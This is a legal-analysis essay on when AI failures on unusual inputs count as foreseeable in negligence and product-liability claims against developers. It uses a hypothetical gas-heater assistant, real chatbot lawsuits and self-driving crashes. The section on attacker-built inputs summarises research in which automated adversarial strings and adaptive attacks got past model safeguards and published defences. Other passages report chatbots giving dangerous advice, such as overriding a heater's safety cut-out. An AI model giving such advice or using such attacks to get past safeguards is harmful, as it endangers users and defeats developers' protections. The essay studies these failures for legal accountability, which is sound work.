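# Which AI failures on strange inputs count as foreseeable for developers

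## Where foreseeability enters a claim against an AI developer

In accident law, foreseeability is a test of what a careful person would have anticipated before someone got hurt. American and English courts use it to decide who must pay for an injury, and for how much of it. Lawyers now argue about it in suits against AI developers because developers cannot list in advance everything their models will produce, and some of it injures people.

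In a hypothetical case, a man's gas heater keeps shutting itself off. He asks the household assistant on his phone for help in a mix of Portuguese and English, with several words garbled, and pastes in forty lines of error log from the heater's app. When people ask the same question in plain English, the assistant tells them to turn off the gas and call an engineer, but it tells him how to override the safety cut-out. He follows the instructions, carbon monoxide fills the room, and he spends three weeks in hospital.

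The assistant runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model trained on broad data that can serve many uses its maker did not choose. The developer is the company that trained and released the model, and the deployer is the appliance firm that built the assistant on it. Neither company had tested a message like his, which makes it a strange input, meaning one that is rare in, or absent from, the model's training and testing. He sues the developer. There are real claims roughly similar to his. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's dangerous medical advice caused him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

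### Duty, breach, cause and damage

The man's claim is for negligence, which is roughly carelessness that injures someone. Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which an injured person can claim compensation apart from any contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed him a duty, that the defendant breached it, that he suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury both in fact and "proximately". That makes five elements if the two kinds of cause are counted separately. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, finds that American state courts examine foreseeability at three of them: duty, breach and proximate cause.

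A judge decides whether the developer owed this man a duty of care. In most states the judge will consider whether the developer could have foreseen harm to someone like him. His claim does not fail just because the developer has never heard of him or his heater. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. How far that duty extends when a model has thousands of possible uses is contested.

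If the developer did owe him care, it breached that duty if it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its position. In the United States, a jury usually decides this by weighing how likely an injury looked beforehand, how severe it might have been, and what precautions the company could have taken. The greater the foreseeable risk, the more care the company owes. Most courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. On that approach, the jury in the heater case would ask whether releasing the model with its existing testing and safeguards created a foreseeable risk of dangerous household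 advice, rather than whether the developer could have foreseen the Portuguese and the error log. It would also ask whether a reasonable developer would have done more, such as testing messages in mixed languages or adding a separate check on answers about gas.

Foreseeability plays no part in factual cause. The man must show that he would have escaped injury but for the developer's breach. This can be hard to show. If the developer skipped tests it should have run, but those tests would have missed this failure anyway, skipping them did not cause his injury.

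Proximate cause limits which consequences of a careless act the defendant must pay for. American courts commonly ask whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless, and here they look more closely at what happened to the particular plaintiff. A claim can fail because nobody would have expected the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim. Carbon monoxide poisoning is one of the most obvious dangers of bad advice about a gas heater, so the man has a strong argument on this point. A cyclist hit by the ambulance on its way to him would find it much harder to win a claim against the developer.

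Damage is the easiest element to establish, because courts everywhere recognise bodily injury. They are far more reluctant when the only loss is money or distress. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer after malfunctioning because of its developer's negligence. He argues that the customer would have no claim against the developer under existing negligence doctrine, because the duty to avoid causing purely economic loss exists only in narrow circumstances.

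English courts use much the same list, though English lawyers call proximate cause "remoteness". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of legal experts, published a legal statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It doesn't bind courts, but judges are likely to consider it. The panel found "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the panel also pointed to simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards as a practical way to prove factual cause. An expert in the heater case could resend the man's message without the error log, or with a check on gas advice in place, and see whether the answer changes.

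### What the developer knew, and what it should have known

A failure can be foreseeable either because the developer knew of the risk (actual knowledge) or because it would have known had it taken reasonable care to find out (constructive knowledge). If constructive knowledge did not count, developers could reduce their legal risk by not testing their systems.

In the heater case, if an engineer had written two months before release that the model's safety behaviour weakened when users switched languages mid-message, the developer had actual knowledge of a problem, even if the note did not mention heaters. If nobody wrote such a note but a week of ordinary testing would have revealed the problem, the developer had constructive knowledge. If the weakness appeared only with this log, in this order, after these words, and no reasonable testing programme would have found it, the developer had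 neither kind of knowledge of the specific fault, and the man must argue that it knew about something broader.

The claimant needs to show that the developer knew of a class of failure, meaning a group of failures with a common cause or pattern. A developer can know about such a class before it meets any particular instance. Much of the disagreement in these cases is about how wide a class the court will accept.

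According to Abungu, courts also look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, to avoid judging with hindsight. A developer that first learns of a weakness from the man's accident did not know of it when it released the model, but it will know of it if the same weakness later hurts someone else.

The UK Taskforce applies the same formula to the developer of a specialised tool, using the example of a company that sells software for reading medical scans. The company may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find them difficult to detect, and that the errors would cause harm. The test does not require the company to know which scan the software will misread.

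### The alternative claim: a defective product

The man might also argue that the assistant, or the model inside it, was a defective product. Under strict product liability he would not have to prove that anyone was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, he would generally need to show that the defendant sold a product, that it was a commercial seller of such products, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect actually and proximately caused him an injury. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can often bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the customer can.

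*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) divides product defects into design defects, manufacturing defects and failures to warn. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, shared by every copy, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan, as when one heater leaves the factory with a cracked valve. A failure to warn means that warnings or instructions are missing or inadequate. Since every user of the assistant gets the same model, the man would most naturally claim that its design or its warnings were defective.

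Product liability differs less from negligence than the term "strict" implies. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mix of standards, some strict and some closer to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Foreseeability also still matters, because sellers are liable for injuries from the foreseeable uses of their products and the plaintiff must still prove proximate cause.

A more basic difficulty is that a model may not be a product at all. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software counts as a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is therefore the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. In England, strict liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which A&O Shearman reports generally covers AI built into a physical object but not AI supplied purely as software or as a service. The man might have a claim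 under the Act if the assistant had come built into the heater, but he probably has none for an app on his phone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has said it will review how the law treats pure software.

### Why the answer depends on the state

American tort law, including negligence, is mostly state law, so it varies by state. Judges made most of it case by case, but state legislatures can change it. California's legislature, for example, has barred defendants from raising an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. On its face, that stops a developer from arguing that the model acted on its own. The developer may still be able to defend its own conduct by arguing that no careful company would have anticipated what the model did.

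The fifty bodies of law get some consistency from the Restatements, influential summaries of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private legal organisation. Courts may adopt the Restatements' rules but don't have to. The Institute recommended strict liability for defective products in 1964, and by the mid-1970s most states had adopted the same rule or a similar one, according to Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*. In its third Restatement, the Institute recommended that judges stop considering foreseeability when they decide on duty, and leave it to juries at the later stages. Arizona and Wisconsin did so, and New Mexico and Kentucky followed later, but Abungu finds that most states still have not. A judge in Arizona and a judge in a state that kept the older approach could therefore treat the heater claim differently before any jury hears it.

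There is no Restatement for AI. The American Law Institute is drafting a set of "Principles" instead because, as Mark Geistfeld, the New York University professor who began the work, said in the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* when the project started in 2024, there was not yet enough case law to restate. Ramakrishnan is now Geistfeld's fellow reporter, so Ramakrishnan's views on negligence may also reach courts through the project.

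### Two arguments about one answer

The developer's best argument is that no one could have foreseen the exact output. The model computed its reply from billions of numerical parameters, and no engineer could have predicted it by inspecting them. The number of possible messages is practically unlimited. The model gave safe advice on every version of the heater question that anyone had thought to try, so the evidence available before the accident wrongly suggested that its advice would be safe. People cannot guard against a danger they have no way to detect. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, whom Abungu discusses, has asked how a court can expect a "reasonable person" to foresee what the system's own builders could not. Another worry is that if a general awareness that AI models sometimes fail makes every failure foreseeable, the developer becomes the insurer of everything its model writes,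 and negligence becomes strict liability in all but name.

The injured man can accept nearly all of this and still have a case, because he can argue that unpredictable output was itself the known risk. The developer released a system that will answer almost any question from almost anyone, knowing that it could not predict the answers and that people ask household assistants about gas. A firework maker who knows that one rocket in ten thousand flies sideways cannot defend himself by saying that he did not know which one. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK Taskforce, which thought it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That wording helps the man because only the kind of act has to be foreseeable, not the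 particular answer.

Abungu goes further and argues that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' choices. They choose complex architectures because these perform better, and they choose to let models act without a rule for every situation. If they reply that the whole industry builds models this way, he answers that courts have often found an industry's custom to fall below reasonable care. That answer is sound, but his suggestion that developers could have picked more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees, is weaker. No decision tree could do the work of a general-purpose model, and a jury is unlikely to count giving up the product as a reasonable precaution. The man's claim does not need this point, though, because it is enough that the developer knew its model was unpredictable and still had choices about where to release it, what to test and which answers to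 check.

Ramakrishnan's own argument has the same gap. To prove breach, a plaintiff must show what the developer should have done about a particular answer, and the developer's knowledge that some answers will be dangerous does not show that. Ramakrishnan proposes that where a model has clearly malfunctioned, courts should let the jury find a breach from the malfunction alone. This would require courts to develop the law, so for now a plaintiff should expect to have to point to a missing precaution.

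Lawsuits against OpenAI already involve disputes over foreseeability. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued the company for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. OpenAI's answer, quoted by Futurism, attributed the harm in part to his "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had engaged with it "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reported. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both defences concern what a user did or intended. The developer in the heater case instead claims surprise at the model's reply to an ordinary question asked in an odd form. A court could reject one kind of defence and accept the other.

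A court could also accept the same defence at one element and reject it at the next. A judge might hold that the developer owed the man a duty, because people plainly will ask a household assistant about heaters. A jury might then find no breach, because the developer had tested mixed-language messages as thoroughly as a reasonable company would and still missed the fault. Or the jury might find a breach and treat proximate cause as obvious. The developer wins if it defeats any one element. Van der Merwe and colleagues caution that these outcomes are hard to predict, because foreseeability is a pliable concept and courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay for it seems unfair.

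## What makes an input strange, and which failures are already known

An input can be strange because it is rare in the model's training data, because the developer's pre-release tests did not include it, or because it would surprise an ordinary person. In the heater case, the developer will call the man's message strange, and the man will reply that he asked a normal question about a heater. Both can be right, because they can be using different senses of the word.

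An input that is strange in one sense is often ordinary in another. Large training sets contain plenty of text that switches between Portuguese and English, so the man's message may have resembled much of the training data even though nobody had tested anything like it. A bilingual heating engineer would have found nothing odd in it. Researchers have also found short strings that look like harmless nicknames to a person but rarely appeared in some models' training data. Developers can also test inputs that are rare everywhere else, for example by writing a thousand artificial messages about an emergency that almost never happens.

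Human expectation is a poor guide to where a model will fail. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people can predict one another's behavior well because they share biology, experiences and often culture. They share none of this with an AI system, so they cannot instinctively foresee what it will do. Developers can learn a system's tendencies by testing it, though Rane thinks they currently have little incentive to. Rane's earlier paper, *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), proposed considering the type of mistakes a model makes as well as the number, and asking whether a person could understand a mistake and limit the damage. A failure that astonishes the user can still hurt the developer in a negligence claim if a careful engineer would have anticipated it.

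Most of these failures occur because training puts few limits on what a model does with inputs unlike its training examples. Developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts those examples well, but a language model will usually produce a fluent answer to unfamiliar inputs too. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that a model gets its general abilities from an enormous range of text, while developers train it to behave safely on a much narrower range. It can therefore be competent in areas where its safety training has little effect. That would explain how the heater assistant could process a garbled bilingual message and describe the safety cut-out correctly, yet leave out the warning it gives when the message is in plain English.

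### Unusual but innocent wording

Changes in wording that a person would ignore can change a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych, Pan and colleagues edited patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or hesitant phrasing. The four models they tested then recommended self-care at home 7 to 9% more often.

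*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models with human experts on the same kind of change. It covers 800 clinical contexts, some of which the researchers rewrote to swap or remove the patient's gender or to make the patient sound more unsure or more expressive. The models answered three yes-or-no treatment questions about each context, and the researchers compared these 28,800 answers with 7,200 human ones. The models were more sensitive than the humans to changes in gender and style, but less sensitive to changes in format, such as a machine-written summary in place of the original text.

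More recent work suggests that the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models and a group of clinicians on triage decisions. On messages with the patient's gender removed, clinicians averaged 83.5% accuracy, GPT-4o 82.8%, and DeepSeek 55.4%. These figures are for a single condition, so they don't show how much the rewording lowered each score. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken.

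This kind of failure was publicly known well before any of these studies. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary users were about three times as likely to get harmful content in languages with little training data as in languages with a lot. The man in the heater case could use this finding to help show that developers knew a model's safety behaviour could vary with the language of the question. However, Portuguese has a great deal of training data, and the study did not concern gas appliances.

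### Garbled text and anomalous tokens

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model learns a numerical representation for each token. A typo can split a familiar word into an unfamiliar sequence of fragments. Forty lines of error log, like those the man pasted in, may consist almost entirely of sequences that rarely appear in conversations.

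Some failures came from the model's token vocabulary. Early in 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, two independent researchers, were studying how OpenAI's older models represented tokens when they noticed a cluster of odd ones near the centre of those representations. As they described in *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a version of GPT-3 often could not repeat these strings when asked, and instead evaded the request, insulted them or produced an unrelated word. Asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a Reddit member who posted in a forum devoted to counting, the model answered "distribute".

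This probably happened because OpenAI built the vocabulary from one collection of text and trained the models on another. The username appeared often enough in the first to get its own token, but so rarely in the second that the models learned almost nothing about it and responded to it almost arbitrarily.

Nobody seems to have published a description of this class before Rumbelow and Watkins. If a model had injured someone through such a token in 2022, its developer could have argued quite convincingly that no careful company would have known to look. That argument became much weaker in 2024, when Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* gave developers an automatic way to search a model's vocabulary for undertrained tokens and reported finding them in many widely used models. A developer can now run such a search before release.

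### Long conversations

With each new message, a chatbot normally processes the earlier conversation, including its own replies, so an early mistake can influence everything that follows. A long conversation is also much harder to test than a single question, because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn.

Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and colleagues measured part of this effect in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction,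 so splitting up the wording did little harm by itself. The models tended to guess at missing details early and stick with the guess after the user supplied the real ones.

The study is limited as evidence in an injury claim because its conversations were short and its tasks had right answers, whereas the suits against OpenAI involve people who talked to a chatbot about their lives for months. A claimant would need to show that safety behaviour also weakens over months of such conversations.

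In February 2023, Microsoft publicly warned that chats of 15 or more questions could lead its new Bing chatbot to give replies that were unhelpful or outside its intended tone, and it capped the length of conversations within days. Adam Raine died more than two years later, in April 2025. OpenAI may have good answers to his family's claim, but it would struggle to argue that nobody knew by then that long conversations could change how a chatbot behaves.

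### Inputs built by an attacker

Attackers look for strange inputs on purpose. They can try variations automatically and keep whatever works, so they can find inputs that no ordinary user would type in a billion conversations. Language models are especially vulnerable because they take in the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as the same kind of text, with no reliable barrier between them.

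Many published defences still fail against attacks designed to beat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most had originally reported that attacks succeeded at rates near zero. The earlier tests had mostly used fixed sets of known attacks, which real attackers have no reason to stick to.

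Researchers knew about this class of failure before general-purpose chatbots existed. Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small for a person to see could make image-recognition systems misidentify pictures. In 2023 Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues used automatic searches on openly available language models to find text that also defeated the safeguards of commercial ones. A developer releasing a model today can expect some attack to succeed, even though it may not know which one.

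### Ordinary questions from people in unusual situations

Sometimes a question is normal, but answering it can be dangerous because of something the user hasn't mentioned. If most people ask the question for a harmless purpose, the answer that suits them may injure someone whose purpose or health is different, unless a clarifying question reveals the difference first.

Doctors described a case of this kind in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in 2025. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and the doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning. They never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific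 health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can be a sensible substitute in some kinds of cleaning. A single case without a transcript is weak evidence of what ChatGPT's answers to him contained, but it clearly shows how the failure can happen.

A similar problem had made the news in 2023, when the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it was giving dieting advice. Such advice might be unremarkable for most adults, but Tessa's users were seeking help with eating disorders. The chatbot's operators also knew far more about their likely users than the maker of a general-purpose assistant usually does.

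### Rare physical scenes

Self-driving cars provide the best-documented failures on strange inputs because regulators and accident investigators publish what they find, although the cars' software is not a general-purpose model. Roads also present familiar things in many combinations, and software that handles pedestrians, bicycles and unlit roads separately may still fail when they appear together.

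On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software misjudged what she was and where she was going.

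The software first classified her as a vehicle, based on radar data. Less than half a second later, using the laser sensor, it classified her as "other", its label for an unknown object. It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and at 2.6 seconds before impact it chose "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been and, without that record, generally predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crossing.

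The software recognised that the woman was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed the system this way because the company feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. The car was doing 39 miles an hour when it hit the woman.

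Before one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a pedestrian crossing mid-block, its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training prepared them for jaywalkers. Uber could have argued in its defence that none of its test cars' 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode involved hitting a pedestrian. But the NTSB concluded that pedestrians crossing mid-block "should be an anticipated safety risk" in cities, so the scene was strange only to the software. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing one. The NTSB does not decide legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in damages suits over the accident, so a claimant would have had to prove the same facts in other ways.

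In Tempe, investigators could trace the error tenth of a second by tenth of a second because Uber's system recorded each classification and predicted path. This qualifies Rane's claim that when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even its creators are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong. A single large neural network that turns camera images directly into steering may not leave such a clear record.

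A stranger case involved Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explained that the software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo began sending out a fix nine days after the collisions. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, covered 444 vehicles and called such an encounter "exceptionally rare".

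Waymo has a good argument that nobody could have foreseen the exact scene in Phoenix, a badly towed pickup that would surprise a human driver too. A claimant would describe the failure more broadly, as software mispredicting the movement of two joined bodies. The industry had public notice of that problem eight months before the Phoenix collisions. In April 2023 Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, recalled 300 cars after one ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its software had predicted the bus's movement from the front section, which it could no longer see, rather than from the rear section directly ahead. It is debatable whether the two failures belong to the same class, since a badly towed pickup moves less regularly than a bending bus.

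The freeway incidents of November 2026 leave much less room for debate. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The resulting recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless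 cars.

Waymo had already recalled cars in June for driving into construction zones. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company attributed the problem to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It stopped freeway driving and updated the software. Waymo reported in an amended filing that it had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and that the update improved recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible one. The October incidents began about three months later.

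Waymo's cars also encountered construction zones routinely. In a May statement quoted by SFist (2026), the company said its cars safely navigated them "more than 10,000 times each day". That figure supports Waymo's case that it took care and that failures were uncommon, but it also makes it hard to describe a construction zone as an input nobody could have tested. In November, Waymo attributed the new recall to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The same article describes a federal inquiry into whether an earlier Waymo update had failed to stop its cars passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

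### Known classes and undescribed ones

If a cone-lined freeway closure had led to an injury in November, Waymo could truthfully have said that its cars had never encountered that arrangement of cones, signs and traffic. But the failure would still have been an unknown instance of a known class. The company had recorded the pattern, had recalled its cars because of it, and could have kept them off freeways until it had stronger evidence that the update worked. The anomalous tokens of 2022 are the clearest example here of a class nobody had described. A developer facing such a failure lacks both the particular input and a description of the problem that would tell it what to search for or guard against.

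Whether a failure counts as known depends on the date, so the same failure can be excusable in one model and careless in its successor, once someone has described that class of failure. Knowing about a class is also little help in predicting how often it will injure someone.

Waymo could still argue that the November incidents had a different technical cause from those in the spring, and so belonged to a new class of failure that its update was never meant to address. A claimant would answer that both involved cars driving into closed freeway lanes, and that a company that had seen this 13 times in the spring should have tested for it whatever the cause. The claimant's description seems fairer because it is specific enough for an engineer to know what to test. A description as broad as "AI systems sometimes make mistakes" would also cover every incident, but Uber would not have known from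 it to prepare its software for people crossing mid-block, and the maker of the heater assistant would not have known to check its gas advice in two languages.

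## Whether developers owe care to people harmed by unusual uses

A judge who decides that a developer owed the injured person no duty of care can end the case before a jury hears it. The judge may assume that everything the claimant alleges is true and still dismiss the claim at the outset, or may grant summary judgment after the lawyers have exchanged evidence. An early dismissal especially helps a developer because the developer may never have to hand over its internal test results.

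A strange input is different from an unusual use. The man in the heater case sent a strange message, but he was using a household assistant to ask about a household heater. Connecting the same model to a home-made insulin pump would be an unusual use, even if every message from the pump was in perfect English. Duty depends mostly on the kind of use and the people it puts at risk, so the man is in a stronger position on the question of duty than his odd message suggests, though how much stronger depends on the state.

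### Palsgraf and the unexpected victim

American lawyers usually begin this subject with *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (Cardozo, 1928), a decision of New York's highest court. Helen Palsgraf was waiting on a platform for her train when two men ran for another that was already moving. One jumped aboard with a package and seemed about to fall. A guard on the train reached out to help him, another pushed him from behind, and the package fell on the rails. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper, and contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales many feet away, which struck Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000.

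Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo and three colleagues dismissed her claim. Cardozo held that even if the guards had been careless towards the man with the package, Palsgraf had to show that they had wronged her. In the opinion, published by the New York Courts, he reasoned that speeding is negligent on a crowded street, where it endangers other travellers, but not on a race course. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote, and nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested a risk to a woman standing so far away.

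William Andrews, dissenting with two colleagues, thought everyone owes the world at large a duty not to endanger others unreasonably. He would have treated the odd course of events as a question of proximate cause, which, as Abungu explains, he wanted a jury to decide, considering fairness and policy. Under Cardozo's approach, a judge can reject a surprising claim without a jury.

*Palsgraf* gives the developer in the heater case limited help. Cardozo was concerned with unexpected victims, and a man who asks how to fix his heater is the most obvious victim of bad advice about it. An upstairs neighbour whose bedroom fills with the same gas is nearly as obvious. Cardozo's reasoning would more plausibly defeat a claim by another patient whose treatment was delayed because the man was in the hospital's only pressure chamber. The developer was surprised by how the accident happened, but Cardozo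 accepted that a defendant need not have had notice of the particular way an accident would happen if the possibility of one was clear.

### How American courts decide duty now

American courts disagree about what has to be foreseeable. The torts scholar Jonathan Cardi reviewed cases from every US jurisdiction. According to Abungu, he found the courts split almost equally among those that ask about the harm, the harm to this plaintiff, the risk, and foreseeability in general. Most look closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of harm.

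Abungu puts New York among the states that look most closely at the facts, including the relationship between the parties, the nature of the harm and the context. In New York, the developer in the heater case would stress that it never dealt with the man, that the appliance firm built the assistant and found its users, and that nobody could have expected this failure on this message. A judge who accepted this argument could end the case. The man would answer that whether anyone could have expected the failure is a question about how carefully the developer behaved, which a jury should decide.

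California starts from a statute that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. To decide whether to make an exception, judges use a list of factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest injured his hand on a cracked tap handle in his host's bathroom. They consider:

- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
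- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury
- how morally blameworthy the conduct was
- whether a duty would help prevent future harm
- what burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community
- whether insurance is available, at what cost, and how common it is.

In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), California's supreme court told judges to apply these factors to a category of conduct rather than to the details of one accident. A truck driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a motorist veered off the road, hit his truck and died. The court considered whether stopping beside a freeway could foreseeably lead to a collision. The reason this motorist left the road did not matter at that stage.

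The developer in the heater case would therefore have to persuade a California judge to exempt a whole category of companies, such as those whose general-purpose models power other firms' household tools. Its best arguments are that the appliance firm was an intermediary between it and the man, and that a duty covering every use of its model would be a heavy burden. But the duty would require only reasonable care, which may be very little for a rare use. The injury is also certain and followed directly from the assistant's instructions, so the man would probably win on the question of duty.

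The Raine family's suit against OpenAI is also in a California court. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, Mandagere (2026) reports that the family argues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had a duty to adopt measures to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT advised Adam Raine more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. That response bears more on whether OpenAI took enough care than on whether it owed a duty of care.

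California courts can find that a company owed no duty of care even when an injury was foreseeable. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video-calling app crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. The family argued that Apple should have locked the app for people driving. A state appeal court held that Apple owed them no duty, largely because the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too weak and the burden on Apple would be too great. The connection is much closer in the heater case, because the assistant told the man to do the thing that injured him.

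Florida's courts ask whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk", meaning a general threat of harm to others. The phrase comes from *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which a man operating a trench-digging machine hit an underground electric cable where the power company had marked the ground as safe. The state's supreme court held that the company owed him a duty, and that how his particular injury came about was a matter for proximate cause. In the heater case, the zone includes anyone who might follow the assistant's instructions about gas or who lives close enough to breathe the fumes. The Portuguese and the error log would matter only later, when the court considers proximate cause. Under this test, a model's wide range of uses tends to enlarge the zone of risk rather than excuse the developer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in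 Florida allowed negligence claims over a chatbot to proceed.

Under section 7 of the third Restatement of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. A judge can make an exception only for a class of cases, and must identify the principle or policy that justifies it. Section 7 leaves foreseeability to later stages of the case. Kentucky made a similar change, mainly because judges had been granting summary judgment to defendants too readily, according to Abungu.

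In a state that follows section 7, the developer in the heater case could not avoid a duty of care by saying that the failure surprised it. It might say that the heater created the risk and its model merely failed to prevent the injury, but this argument is weak because the safety cut-out was protecting the man until the assistant told him how to override it. The developer could also ask for an exception, arguing that general-purpose AI is too valuable to burden with open-ended duties. To grant one, the judge would have to be willing to rule that developers owe no duty to anyone injured in the same way. Even under section 7, the man might not get a trial, because a judge can still grant summary judgment if no reasonable jury could find that the developer was careless.

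### Abungu's case for a broad duty

Abungu wants courts like New York's to stop ending AI cases at this stage. He argues that developers should not escape liability by citing an AI's opacity and unpredictability if those result from the developers' own choices. He also thinks judges should decide whether a duty exists by considering broad categories of harm.

Abungu's claim about design choices draws on work by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and two colleagues on "abstraction", which means defining a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. An engineer designing a coffee machine, for example, works on turning water and beans into coffee and treats the source of the beans as someone else's responsibility. In Abungu's account, AI developers similarly define their task as getting accurate outputs, and leave out whether anyone can explain those outputs. When they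 use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different strategies and receives rewards for good results, they specify the reward and leave the model to find a strategy that earns it.

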